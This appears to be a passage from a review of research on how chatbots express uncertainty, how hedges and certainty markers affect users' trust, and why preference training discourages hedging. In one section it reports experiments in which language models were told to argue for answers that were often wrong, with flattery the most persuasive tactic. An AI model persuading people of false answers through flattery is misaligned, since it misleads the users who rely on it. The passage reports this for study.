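Zhou and colleagues found that after the overconfident errors, people also misread hedges. Players relied on 9% of hedged answers, although none was right, compared with 3% "in the control setting". The 3% is puzzling, because reliance on hedges was 9.5% in the first version of the game, according to the paper's appendix. It fits the version with well-placed wording much better, where reliance on hedges started at 7% and fell to about 1%. If that is the intended comparison, the effect is real but small, at roughly one extra answer per person, since each player saw about 20 hedged answers in the overconfident version.

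It also explains only part of the lasting loss. About 15 of the last 30 answers were hedged, and relying on 9% of them produces one or two mistakes. The other two or three mistakes must have come from looking up right answers that Marvin had marked as certain. The main lasting damage was therefore underreliance, as people kept double-checking a system that had become trustworthy. Outside the game, this would waste their time but seldom lead them to believe something false.

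Such caution is not unreasonable, because nobody told the players that Marvin had improved. A player who kept a tally would have seen right answers with ten of the first 15 certainty markers, and with 25 of all 30 by the end of the game. That is 83%, even though every marked answer since round 20 had been right. The player's mistake was to act on the remaining doubt when the scoring rule still favoured relying on Marvin.

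The scoring rule may partly explain why underconfidence had no such lasting effect. A player who trusted a false "I'm sure" lost a point, while one who looked up a hedged answer that turned out to be right lost nothing. Similarly, a confident error can embarrass chatbot users or cost them money, while an unnecessary hedge takes only a moment to check. Underconfidence did confuse players while it lasted, since they scored 66% when simply following the wording would have given them 75%. Looking up every hedged answer can't explain that gap, so some players must have begun relying on hedged answers that were wrong, or doubting answers that Marvin had marked as certain.

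About 20 people per version is a small sample, and the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who weren't trying. This raised the average scores. If the five people removed from the well-placed version had scored 50%, for example, the average for everyone would have been 88% rather than 97%. The same rule applied in every version, so the comparison between versions is more reliable than the scores themselves. But a player who lost faith in Marvin and looked everything up would also have scored badly, so the filter may have removed some of the people whom overconfidence had affected most.

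The averages also don't show how the damage was spread among players. If 15 of 20 players had recovered fully and the other five had looked up every answer from round 21 on, the group would have scored 86%. So the result could mean that everyone became slightly wary or that a quarter of the players stopped relying on Marvin. Zhou and colleagues report no significance test for the difference, and they describe the harm as long-term although it lasted 30 rounds within a single game. They cite an earlier experiment with numerical confidence, by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in which people also recovered more easily from underconfidence than from overconfidence. It is reasonable to believe that early confident errors make people wary for a while, but we can't tell from the game how long the wariness lasts or how many people it affects.

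### When the overconfidence is steady

Larger samples suggest that people can learn to correct for an overconfident system if it is consistently overconfident. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI judged to have the most dots and how confident it was, as a percentage. They said whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning how the percentages related to whether the AI was right.

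The AI was right half the time. Some participants saw reasonable confidence percentages, others saw percentages that were too high or too low, and a final group saw reversed ones, where lower confidence meant a better chance of being right. Over 50 rounds, people's accuracy in judging the AI rose from 62% to 86% with reasonable percentages, from 55% to 87% with overconfident ones and from 62% to 88% with underconfident ones. At first, people accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the last ten rounds, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

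This looks more hopeful than the result with Marvin, but the two were overconfident in different ways. Li and Steyvers's AI still gave right answers higher percentages than wrong ones, so participants only had to learn to treat anything below about 75% as probably wrong. The AI had poor calibration but excellent discrimination, in the terms used for users' confidence. Marvin's false certainty looked exactly like his true certainty, so participants couldn't have learned to tell them apart, however much they practiced. His habits also changed partway through, while the AI's stayed the same, so the dot experiment doesn't test how well people recover once a system improves.

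The reversed percentages were much harder to learn. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People evidently start out strongly expecting more confidence to mean a better answer, as Marvin's players did with words. Many will adjust how far they apply that expectation, but far fewer will drop it.

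Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence *c*, the person gives it a probability *v* of being right, where

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is the weight they give its stated confidence. On average, participants began with *b* at about 0.60 and *w* at about 0.69, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 65% and a stated 90% to mean about 89%. After each round, *b* and *w* shift in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and *v*.

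A confident error therefore changes a person's belief much more than a confident success does. Suppose a person learns at a rate of 0.18, the middle of the range that Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting the model to their data. One wrong answer at 90% confidence lowers the person's belief in the next such answer from 89% to 76%, while one right answer would have raised it only to 90%. After the error, it takes about five right answers in a row to restore the belief to 89%. This may partly explain why Marvin's players recovered slowly, although a player who gave an answer a 76% chance of being right should still have relied on it.

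### Users who never find out

All of this learning depended on immediate feedback, which chatbot users often lack. A person who asks about a drug or a point of law may not discover for months, if ever, that the answer was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without immediate feedback.

Their participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. In most of the four experiments, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much this record affected participants' willingness to be persuaded.

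When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. People's trust was high from the start, did not grow with good advice, and fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

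Even with feedback, four conversations gave people only a rough sense of how accurate a model was. Among the 123 students analysed in the first experiment, the always-right model shifted people's confidence 14 points further towards its answer than the half-right model did. The two models did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded.

The models' answers in these experiments were meant to persuade and did not signal doubt, so the results don't show whether honest hedges could replace feedback. They do show that users can't be expected to notice a system's errors by themselves, at least on questions they know little about. On average, people in a preliminary test got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Marvin's players learned quickly because they were given feedback.

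### Why training discourages hedges

Well-placed hedges are very informative, but the models in 2023 rarely used them. Zhou and colleagues traced this partly to the last stage of training. Developers collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models produced more hedges than certainty markers before this stage, but fewer after it.

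The researchers then examined four public collections of preferred and rejected texts. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and certainty markers appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, texts with hedges won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with certainty markers. Raters therefore liked plain text best, text with certainty markers second, and hedged text least, though the margins were small.

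Even these margins may overstate raters' dislike of hedging. When the researchers asked models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers with certainty markers were right 53% of the time. If the texts in the collections followed the same pattern, raters may have rejected some hedged texts because the content was wrong or unhelpful, rather than because of the wording. Comparing how often hedges appear in preferred and rejected texts can't separate these two explanations.

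A reward model's scores give clearer evidence, because the researchers could change the wording while keeping the question the same. They had a public reward model score answers to questions about capital cities that opened in different ways. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certainty markers 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The scale has no natural unit, but the order matches the raters' preferences. Marvin's players, by contrast, treated plain answers and certainty markers almost alike. A chatbot trained to score well on this reward model would learn to avoid both kinds of marker, especially hedges. Its users would then take many of its guesses for confident answers.

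These models date from 2023 or earlier, but the bias has outlasted them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested more recent reward models against a simple standard. With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, the reward *r* should follow the order

*r*(C) ≥ *r*(C + U) ≥ *r*(I + U) ≥ *r*(I)

A correct answer should rank above a wrong one even when the correct answer is hedged, and a hedged wrong answer should rank above a plain wrong one. This standard would itself reward some hedging. In practice, adding uncertainty to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

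The researchers reduced this bias by finding a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponds to hedging and using it to correct the scores. Every model they tested then scored hedged answers more favourably, especially where the model was itself uncertain. But Liu and Cohan found that current chatbots still lack faithful wording, and a fairer reward model would remove only one obstacle to it.

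### Friendly, fluent and wrong

Raters and users respond to more than explicit markers of certainty. Whether a plain answer is curt or chatty may also affect how far people believe it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to help test what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to Penn State University's announcement of the study (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

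People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", meaning that people were less inclined to see a chatty assistant as a machine without judgement or feeling. Neither the abstract nor the announcement gives the size of the effect, so it is hard to compare with the effect of a hedge. Since the assistant's information was always false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people believe everything more or makes them worse at telling true from false.

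A Dutch result points in the same direction. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a 2026 research news page, reports that users rated an eloquent system giving incorrect information as highly as a curt system giving correct answers. Because the two systems differed in both style and accuracy, the equal ratings could mean that eloquence made up for the errors, or that users noticed neither difference. The page gives no ratings or number of participants, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

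Other experiments suggest that conversation itself makes chatbots more persuasive. Jones and colleagues found live discussions substantially more persuasive than a bare statement that the assistant's answer was A or B. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warmer chatbot led people to agree more often with its incorrect answers, even though they had fact-checking tools.

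A pleasant manner is not always dangerous. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to false answers. Politeness, warmth and chattiness are different things, and a polite system may make it easier for people to disagree with it.

A small study at Aalborg University varied both the certainty and the style of a chatbot's answers, which used the phrases "I'm sure that…", "I think maybe…", "The system has found that…" or "The system may have found that…". Confident answers increased trust, particularly in the chatbot's competence, and participants more often chose the confident chatbot as their main source. But some participants grew suspicious when it seemed too sure of itself. The study had only 24 participants, too few to show how common this reaction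 is.

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a warning or a verification button could undo the effect of a friendly manner. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had a verification button they could click, some had to click the button before continuing, and some had neither icon nor button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. Sceptical people were probably more likely to click when it was optional, so part of their lower trust may have existed before they clicked. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but the announcement gives no separate result for it.

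General warnings can be useful even though the icon failed. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment with 419 people, a warning about false AI-generated content lowered the perceived accuracy of texts with minor and major errors, but did not significantly change how people judged genuine texts. Its effect was more selective than that of the random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment. However, this selectivity requires readers who can spot errors once warned, and they would have seen no sign of error in wrong answers about the obscure capitals in Marvin's game.

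Tools also help only people who use them. Yazan and colleagues found that some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. For users who never check, the wording of the answer may be the only warning they get.

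## How strong the hedge is, and whether it matches the model's confidence

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, and Zhou and colleagues scripted Marvin's. A real chatbot could base its hedges on the language model's internal probabilities, which contain some information about whether its answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches users when a model explains its answers in the usual way. They then estimated how much more would reach users if the strength of the wording matched the model's confidence.

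Their two main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions with four options from MMLU, a large test of school and professional knowledge, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. The others saw trivia questions with short answers from GPT-4o mini.

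### Reading confidence from token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives each possible next token a probability. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers read out the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's reply, and rescaled them to add up to one:

confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

Suppose the model gives 0.36 to A, 0.24 to B, 0.12 to C and 0.08 to D, and the remaining 0.20 to tokens that aren't answers. Its answer is then A, with a confidence of 0.36 / 0.80, or 45%.

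Trivia questions have no list of options to compare, so the researchers had the model answer, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They measured the model's confidence as the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

Participants saw an explanation instead of these numbers. The researchers got it by prompting the model a second time with its answer already filled in. For the default explanations, the prompt asked the model to explain the answer, not assess it, so the model had little reason to express doubt. This makes the default explanations a harsh test of how chatbots normally communicate, but only slightly, because Zhou and colleagues found that models seldom hedge unless asked.

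### What the default explanations fail to convey

With default explanations, which 122 of the participants saw, the models' confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than the users' confidence. The AUC was 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.59 to 0.60 for each model's users. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence would be higher for the right one about three times in four, and the average user's about three times in five.

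Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. The models' scores fall within the usual range that Yona and colleagues found. The users' scores may be slightly too low, because the formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties, instead of the usual half. If the researchers used that formula, people would have lost points for favouring round numbers, which produce more ties.

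The calibration gap is the difference in ECE between the model's confidence and users' confidence. For GPT-3.5, the error was 0.10 for the model and 0.26 for users, and for PaLM2 it was 0.15 and 0.29. Most of the users' error on these questions was overconfidence. On the trivia questions the gap was small, 0.14 against 0.17, partly because GPT-4o mini was poorly calibrated too. It was underconfident, while its users were more often overconfident.

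Some of the users' overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than a random sample would have. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who knew the 85% figure and gave it as their estimate for every question would have had an ECE of 0.22, worse than the participants' error. The choice of questions can explain little of the overconfidence about GPT-3.5, which got 63% of the full set right and 55% of the selected questions, and almost none of it for PaLM2 (51% and 50%).

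The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because AUC depends only on the ranking. It is also the more worrying gap for current systems. All three models are old, and current ones would get more of these questions right, so a user who believes nearly everything would be less overconfident but no better at spotting the remaining errors.

Participants who thought they knew more about a topic did little better than the others. Those who expected to get more than half of GPT-3.5's questions on the topic right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, and the researchers found no evidence that this difference was real.

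### Three strengths and three lengths

Another 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Explanations with each opening came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest version was a single sentence with no reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

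Every question appeared in all nine versions about equally often, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Participants saw "I am sure" as often when the model's confidence was low as when it was high. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the results, described the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence, but the researchers made that link afterwards, in their analysis.

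The wording strongly affected people's confidence in the answers. They were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident in those with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those with "I am sure". For each model, the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wordings differed in their effect as if they did not (a Bayes factor above 100). However, people did not all react alike. Across the nine versions, the average correlation between two people's ratings was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for the trivia.

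The hedged explanations sometimes differed in more than their opening words. The researchers had asked the model to explain why it was not sure, so it gave reasons for doubt. One question asks what two carts have in common after a moving one hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The right answer is A, their velocity. The short hedged explanation gave a muddled argument that the velocities might differ, then said the correct answer was D. A reader who doubted A after this was responding to a contradiction as well as to a hedge.

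A further experiment with 81 people largely removed this problem. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 to rewrite their default explanations as if unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. The hedged cart explanation began "I am not entirely sure, but I believe" and then gave the usual physics. The results followed the same pattern, so the effect does not seem to depend on invented reasons for doubt.

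Participants were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and more confident in short ones than in the bare sentence. Yet the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and there was moderate evidence of no difference between them. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality. This may be a little unfair to the participants, because a longer explanation usually contains more reasons, and it is sensible to believe a claim more when someone gives reasons for it. But language models can produce plausible reasons for wrong answers too, and few participants knew enough physics or law to recognise them.

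Explanations affect people's decisions in much the same way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people agreed with a model more often when it explained its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time. One participant wrote that an answer without an explanation was "too hard to trust". A long explanation can therefore counteract a hedge at its start, so tests of a hedge need to keep the length the same.

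Both AUC figures from the second experiment, 0.54 and 0.57, are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 that users reached with default explanations, probably because people took the wording seriously. When "I am sure" appears at random, following it makes people less able to use whatever they could tell from the explanation itself. A company that added hedges without tying them to the model's confidence could leave its users worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

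### Choosing the wording by two thresholds

To link wording to confidence, Steyvers and colleagues used a simple rule. If *p* is the model's confidence and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are two thresholds, the answer begins with

- "I am not sure" if *p* ≤ *θ*₁
- "I am somewhat sure" if *θ*₁ < *p* ≤ *θ*₂
- "I am sure" if *p* > *θ*₂

They looked for the thresholds that gave the best combination of AUC and ECE in users' ratings. These were 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. An answer with 68% confidence would therefore begin with "I am somewhat sure" if it came from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, but "I am sure" if it came from GPT-4o mini. The stronger wording makes some sense because GPT-4o mini was underconfident, and its answers were right more often than its probabilities implied.

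No participant used a system that followed this rule. The researchers simulated one by keeping only the existing ratings where the wording matched what the rule would have chosen. The table compares the results with those for default explanations. The rows for rewritten explanations come from the further experiment, where the researchers applied the same kind of rule.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
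|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (ECE, lower is better)** | | | |
| Model confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| User confidence, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| User confidence, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| User confidence, matched wording in rewritten explanations | 0.158 | 0.195 | |
| **Discrimination (AUC, higher is better)** | | | |
| Model confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
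| User confidence, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| User confidence, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| User confidence, matched wording in rewritten explanations | 0.678 | 0.689 | |

Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed about two-thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM2. It also improved calibration for all three. Users of GPT-4o mini ended up better calibrated than the model, which was possible because the researchers had fitted the thresholds to how often the answers were right.

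People can make these gains without understanding the questions or knowing what is wrong with a doubtful answer. Suppose a system gives ten right and ten wrong answers, and marks seven of the right ones and three of the wrong ones "I am sure" and the rest "I am not sure". Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 100 pairs. A user who knows nothing about the subject but believes the wording will rate the right answer higher in 49 pairs, the same in 42 and lower in 9. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.70, about what the participants achieved.

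The fitted figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same ratings they used to measure the improvement. Across the many other thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.649 and the ECE 0.203. Both are better than with default explanations, but the improvement is a little over half as large as with the fitted thresholds. These averages include thresholds nobody would choose, so the true gain probably lies between the average gain and the fitted one.

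It is harder to say how the simulation would compare with real use. The selection kept about a third of the ratings, some 13 per person, and those people had read a mixture in which the wording meant nothing. If they noticed, they would have paid less attention to the wording than they should in a faithful system. Marvin's players learned within 20 rounds to follow well-placed wording almost perfectly, which suggests that real users with feedback might gain more than the simulation shows. But users who see the same three openings every day may stop reading them.

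The rule also can't convey information that the model's confidence doesn't contain. In the puzzle task of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, GPT-4.1's average confidence, measured from its token probabilities, was 97%, but only 53% of its moves were right. Asking the model separately to divide its confidence among the available pieces lowered the average to 55% and the ECE from 0.44 to 0.15, but left the AUC at about 0.65. Raising the thresholds can correct for uniform overconfidence, but not for confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. With the three models in that study, hedging whenever the model's uncertainty was above its median would have marked 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

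Some errors barely lower a model's confidence. When the researchers put several pieces similar to the right one on the board, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, while the model's stated uncertainty barely changed. The model usually put almost as much confidence in one of the similar pieces as it would have put in the right one, rather than spreading its confidence over them. A system whose wording faithfully matched its confidence would describe such a choice as certain.

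Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. The same researchers could not obtain them for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. People who build on such models have to ask the model how confident it is, or ask it the same question repeatedly and compare the answers.

### Why the users' own answers did not improve

After judging each multiple-choice answer, participants chose an answer themselves. Those who saw GPT-3.5's answers got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model, and those who saw PaLM2's got 45% right, compared with 47%. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not change participants' accuracy.

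Simple arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right. A user who knows nothing about the subject can only guess among the other three options, each of which is right with probability (1 − *p*)/3. Switching pays only if

(1 − *p*)/3 > *p*

which means that *p* must be below one quarter. But the system's answer is the most probable of four options, so the model's confidence in it can't be below one quarter. If that confidence is accurate, a user with nothing else to go on should accept every answer, including the ones marked "I am not sure". Perfect awareness would not change a single decision.

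Participants had some knowledge of their own. They chose the system's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing among the other options. But the model was right on 39% of those same questions, so participants would have been right more often if they had kept its answers.

Hedges are more useful when people can check the answers. Suppose half of a system's answers begin with "I am not sure" and are right 40% of the time, while the other half begin with "I am sure" and are right 85% of the time. A user who accepts everything gets 62.5% right. One who rejects the hedged answers and guesses among the three remaining options gets 52.5%. But a user who gets 74% right by looking things up, as Kim and colleagues' participants without AI did, can check only the hedged answers and reach 79.5%, which is better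 than looking everything up and takes half as many lookups. The same hedge can therefore lower accuracy by 10 points, leave it unchanged or raise it by 17, depending on what the user does next. Steyvers and colleagues let participants only accept or switch answers, and in the trivia experiments told them not to look anything up.

An earlier study of numerical confidence, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang et al., 2020), had a similar result. People who saw an AI's confidence trusted it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their joint decisions with the AI were no more accurate. The researchers had expected people to do better than the AI on its low-confidence cases, but those cases were hard for people too. The researchers suggest that the result could change if the person and the AI had different information, for example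 if a doctor had examined the patient and the AI had read the scans.

Even a well-calibrated number may not be enough for good decisions. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that in some situations a perfectly rational person who uses calibrated confidence will always make worse decisions than they could. This can happen because calibration is an average. Suppose a system's "60%" answers to yes-or-no questions are right 90% of the time when the user has no opinion and 30% of the time when the user suspects a mistake, and that both cases are equally common. The 60% is correct overall, but a user who relied on it would abandon suspicions that are usually justified. The paper shows that the person can decide optimally if the confidence values are suitably aligned with their own judgement, and that calibrating the values separately within groups of cases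 can achieve this.

### Whether a medium tone is best

Xu, Song and Lee seem to reach a different conclusion about how strong the wording should be. Their 156 participants got advice from a language model while playing Codenames, a game in which players use one-word clues to find their team's words on a grid. Each participant saw advice that expressed one level of uncertainty, either low, medium or high. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust, the most satisfaction and the best performance, regardless of how accurate the advice was.

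The preference for a medium tone does not necessarily count against matching the wording to the model's confidence. Xu and colleagues describe "medium" as "expressed in plain text", so it did not mean "I am somewhat sure". *Why Bother Me Again?* likewise reports that people in this experiment preferred plain advice to advice with hedges or certainty markers. The experiment therefore probably compared a plain answer with one that had a marker in either direction, whereas participants in Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment saw a marker on every answer.

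The experiments may also have differed in how much participants could learn from the wording. Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw all three strengths and could treat each as a clue about a particular answer. If each of Xu and colleagues' players saw the same level throughout, the wording could not help them tell good advice from bad. It only set the tone, and people would understandably tire of an adviser who is always unsure, or distrust one who is always certain. A certainty marker is more informative when the same system sometimes expresses doubt, which may also be why "I am sure" produced the highest confidence in one experiment but not the most trust in the other.

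The result for performance is harder to reconcile. If markers worked only by making people accept more or less advice, hedges should have helped when the advice was mostly wrong, and certainty markers when it was mostly right. Instead, players did best with plain answers in both cases. Perhaps the markers distracted them, or perhaps the differences were small and partly due to chance. The project page gives no averages or effect sizes, and an even split would put only 52 people at each level of uncertainty, and fewer still for each level of accuracy. Unlike most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants, the players had relevant knowledge of their own, since anyone can judge whether two words are related. That gave them more room to improve on the advice or make it worse.

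A medical experiment also favours moderation, but in how much people are told about the uncertainty rather than in how doubtful the answer is. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no, moderate or high levels of information about its uncertainty. They conclude that a moderate level best supports appropriate reliance.

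Their evidence for preferring a moderate level to a high one is also thin. Both levels improved people's mental models of the system and made it less of a strain to use, and these two improvements accounted for the better reliance. The high level's only shortcoming was that it didn't make the system seem more transparent, and perceived transparency did not contribute significantly to the effect on reliance.

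## What "likely" means to people and to models

Steyvers and colleagues chose the openings and set the thresholds, so they could decide what "I am somewhat sure" meant. Ordinary chatbots generate their own wording, so a user who reads that an answer is "likely" to be right has to guess what probability the word stands for. The guess helps only if the model uses the word in roughly that sense.

### Turning words into percentages

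The simplest way to find out what people understand by a word is to ask them for a percentage and average the replies. Some researchers instead ask for a range or have people use a rating scale. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined four earlier publications that had used different methods. They arrived at averages for 115 phrases, with a mean of 336 ratings behind each, including these:

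| Phrase | Average probability people give it |
|---|---|
| almost certain | 92% |
| very likely | 85% |
| sure | 83% |
| likely | 66% |
| I think | 63% |
| can | 57% |
| think | 49% |

Averages from such mixed sources are rough. For example, "I think" averages 14 points higher than "think", and "absolutely certain" averages 92%, the same as "almost certain".

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, reports that people use or understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The range is wide partly because one group of people takes the word to mean close to zero and another takes it to mean close to fifty-fifty.

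Context also changes what a probability word means. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. Listeners seem to assume that the speaker is softening bad news. "Likely" has no single correct value, so researchers who compare models with people can only use people's average interpretation as a benchmark.

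### Asking models what the words mean

In a study published in npj Complexity, Zhisheng Tang, Ke Shen and Mayank Kejriwal asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, several LLaMA models and the Chinese model ERNIE-4.0 to put percentages on 17 phrases in dozens of contexts. Ballon writes in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from their university, that the models differed significantly from people on 13 of the phrases. People took "likely" to mean about a two-thirds chance, while GPT-4 was often closer to four-fifths. People and GPT-4 agreed well on extreme phrases such as "almost certain". In several cases, GPT-3.5 was closer to people than the more advanced GPT-4.

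The models' estimates also varied less between contexts when a sentence contained "he" or "she" instead of "they". Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, describes this as an effect of changing "he" to "she". Ballon reports more specifically that it made no difference which of those two pronouns appeared.

A newer comparison found models much closer to people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what percentage each of 11 expressions meant, repeating each question ten times. They compared the answers with a summary of 20 older studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did and matched people's percentages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible",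 which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Using the 42% that Ulmer and colleagues report for people would reduce that difference from 14 points to 9.

For the other words, the difference can be worked out from pairs of opposites. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, where 100 would mean that the two words divide the scale exactly between them. The models' averages are about 11 points higher in total, or between 5 and 6 points per word. The difference is about 4 points per word for "probable" and "improbable", and between 1 and 2 for "very likely" and "very unlikely".

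GPT-4's reading of "likely" in the npj Complexity study was about 13 points too high, so the difference was in the same direction in both studies but not of the same size. Newer models may be better at interpreting the word. Petridis and colleagues also gave the models words on their own, whereas Tang and colleagues put them in sentences and longer passages, where the surrounding text could also affect the estimate.

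Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave it a number between 0 and 100, asked for a word to describe that probability, and in a separate query asked what number the word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four small models had average errors above 25, the error they would have had by answering 50 every time.

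### Reading a word and using it

The headline of Kejriwal's article says that chatbots "mean 80% when they say 'likely'". Neither study shows this, because both asked models to interpret the word rather than use it in their own answers. A model might define "likely" sensibly and still use the word for answers it has little confidence in.

If models did write "likely" only when they were 80% confident, users would read it as 66% and trust the answers slightly too little, which is a fairly mild problem. Petridis and colleagues point out that the same upward shift does more harm with "side effects are unlikely", because the patient would imagine a smaller risk than the model had estimated. The error is reversed when a chatbot rewrites someone else's text, since a model that interprets a doctor's "likely" as 80% might replace it with a phrase that sounds more certain than the doctor intended.

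Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o and other models answer questions using likelihood phrases from a list. They then gave each phrase the value that best predicted whether the answers containing it were correct. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's "almost certain" got a value of 68%, compared with 92% for people. Its "very likely" got 36% versus 85%, and its "likely" got 0% versus 66%.

These values look too extreme to take literally, since GPT-4o was probably not wrong every time it called an answer "likely". The lowest value in the published list is exactly 0 and the highest exactly 1, so the researchers may have stretched the values to fill the scale. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" also have the same value to three decimal places, which suggests that each value was based on little data. The order of the phrases is probably more informative than the numbers, and it is also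 odd, because it puts "I think" far above "very likely".

GPT-4o was also among the 19 models Petridis and colleagues tested, and in that test it ranked the expressions in the usual order. It apparently interprets "very likely" correctly but doesn't use the phrase with that meaning.

### A different meaning, or no fixed meaning

A model can use a word differently from people and still use it consistently. Suppose a model writes "likely" whenever it is about 80% confident. Its users will underrate these answers at first but can learn to correct for this, as Li and Steyvers's participants did with a consistently underconfident AI. The developer could also display "80%" next to the word. Kejriwal makes a similar suggestion in Ballon's article.

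Now suppose another model writes "likely" when it is 50% confident about chemistry and 90% confident about geography. If it gets equal numbers of questions on each subject, the word stands for 70% on average, which is close to what people expect. This model would do better than the first in a comparison of averages, but users would learn much less from its "likely" about any particular answer, even if the average were displayed next to the word.

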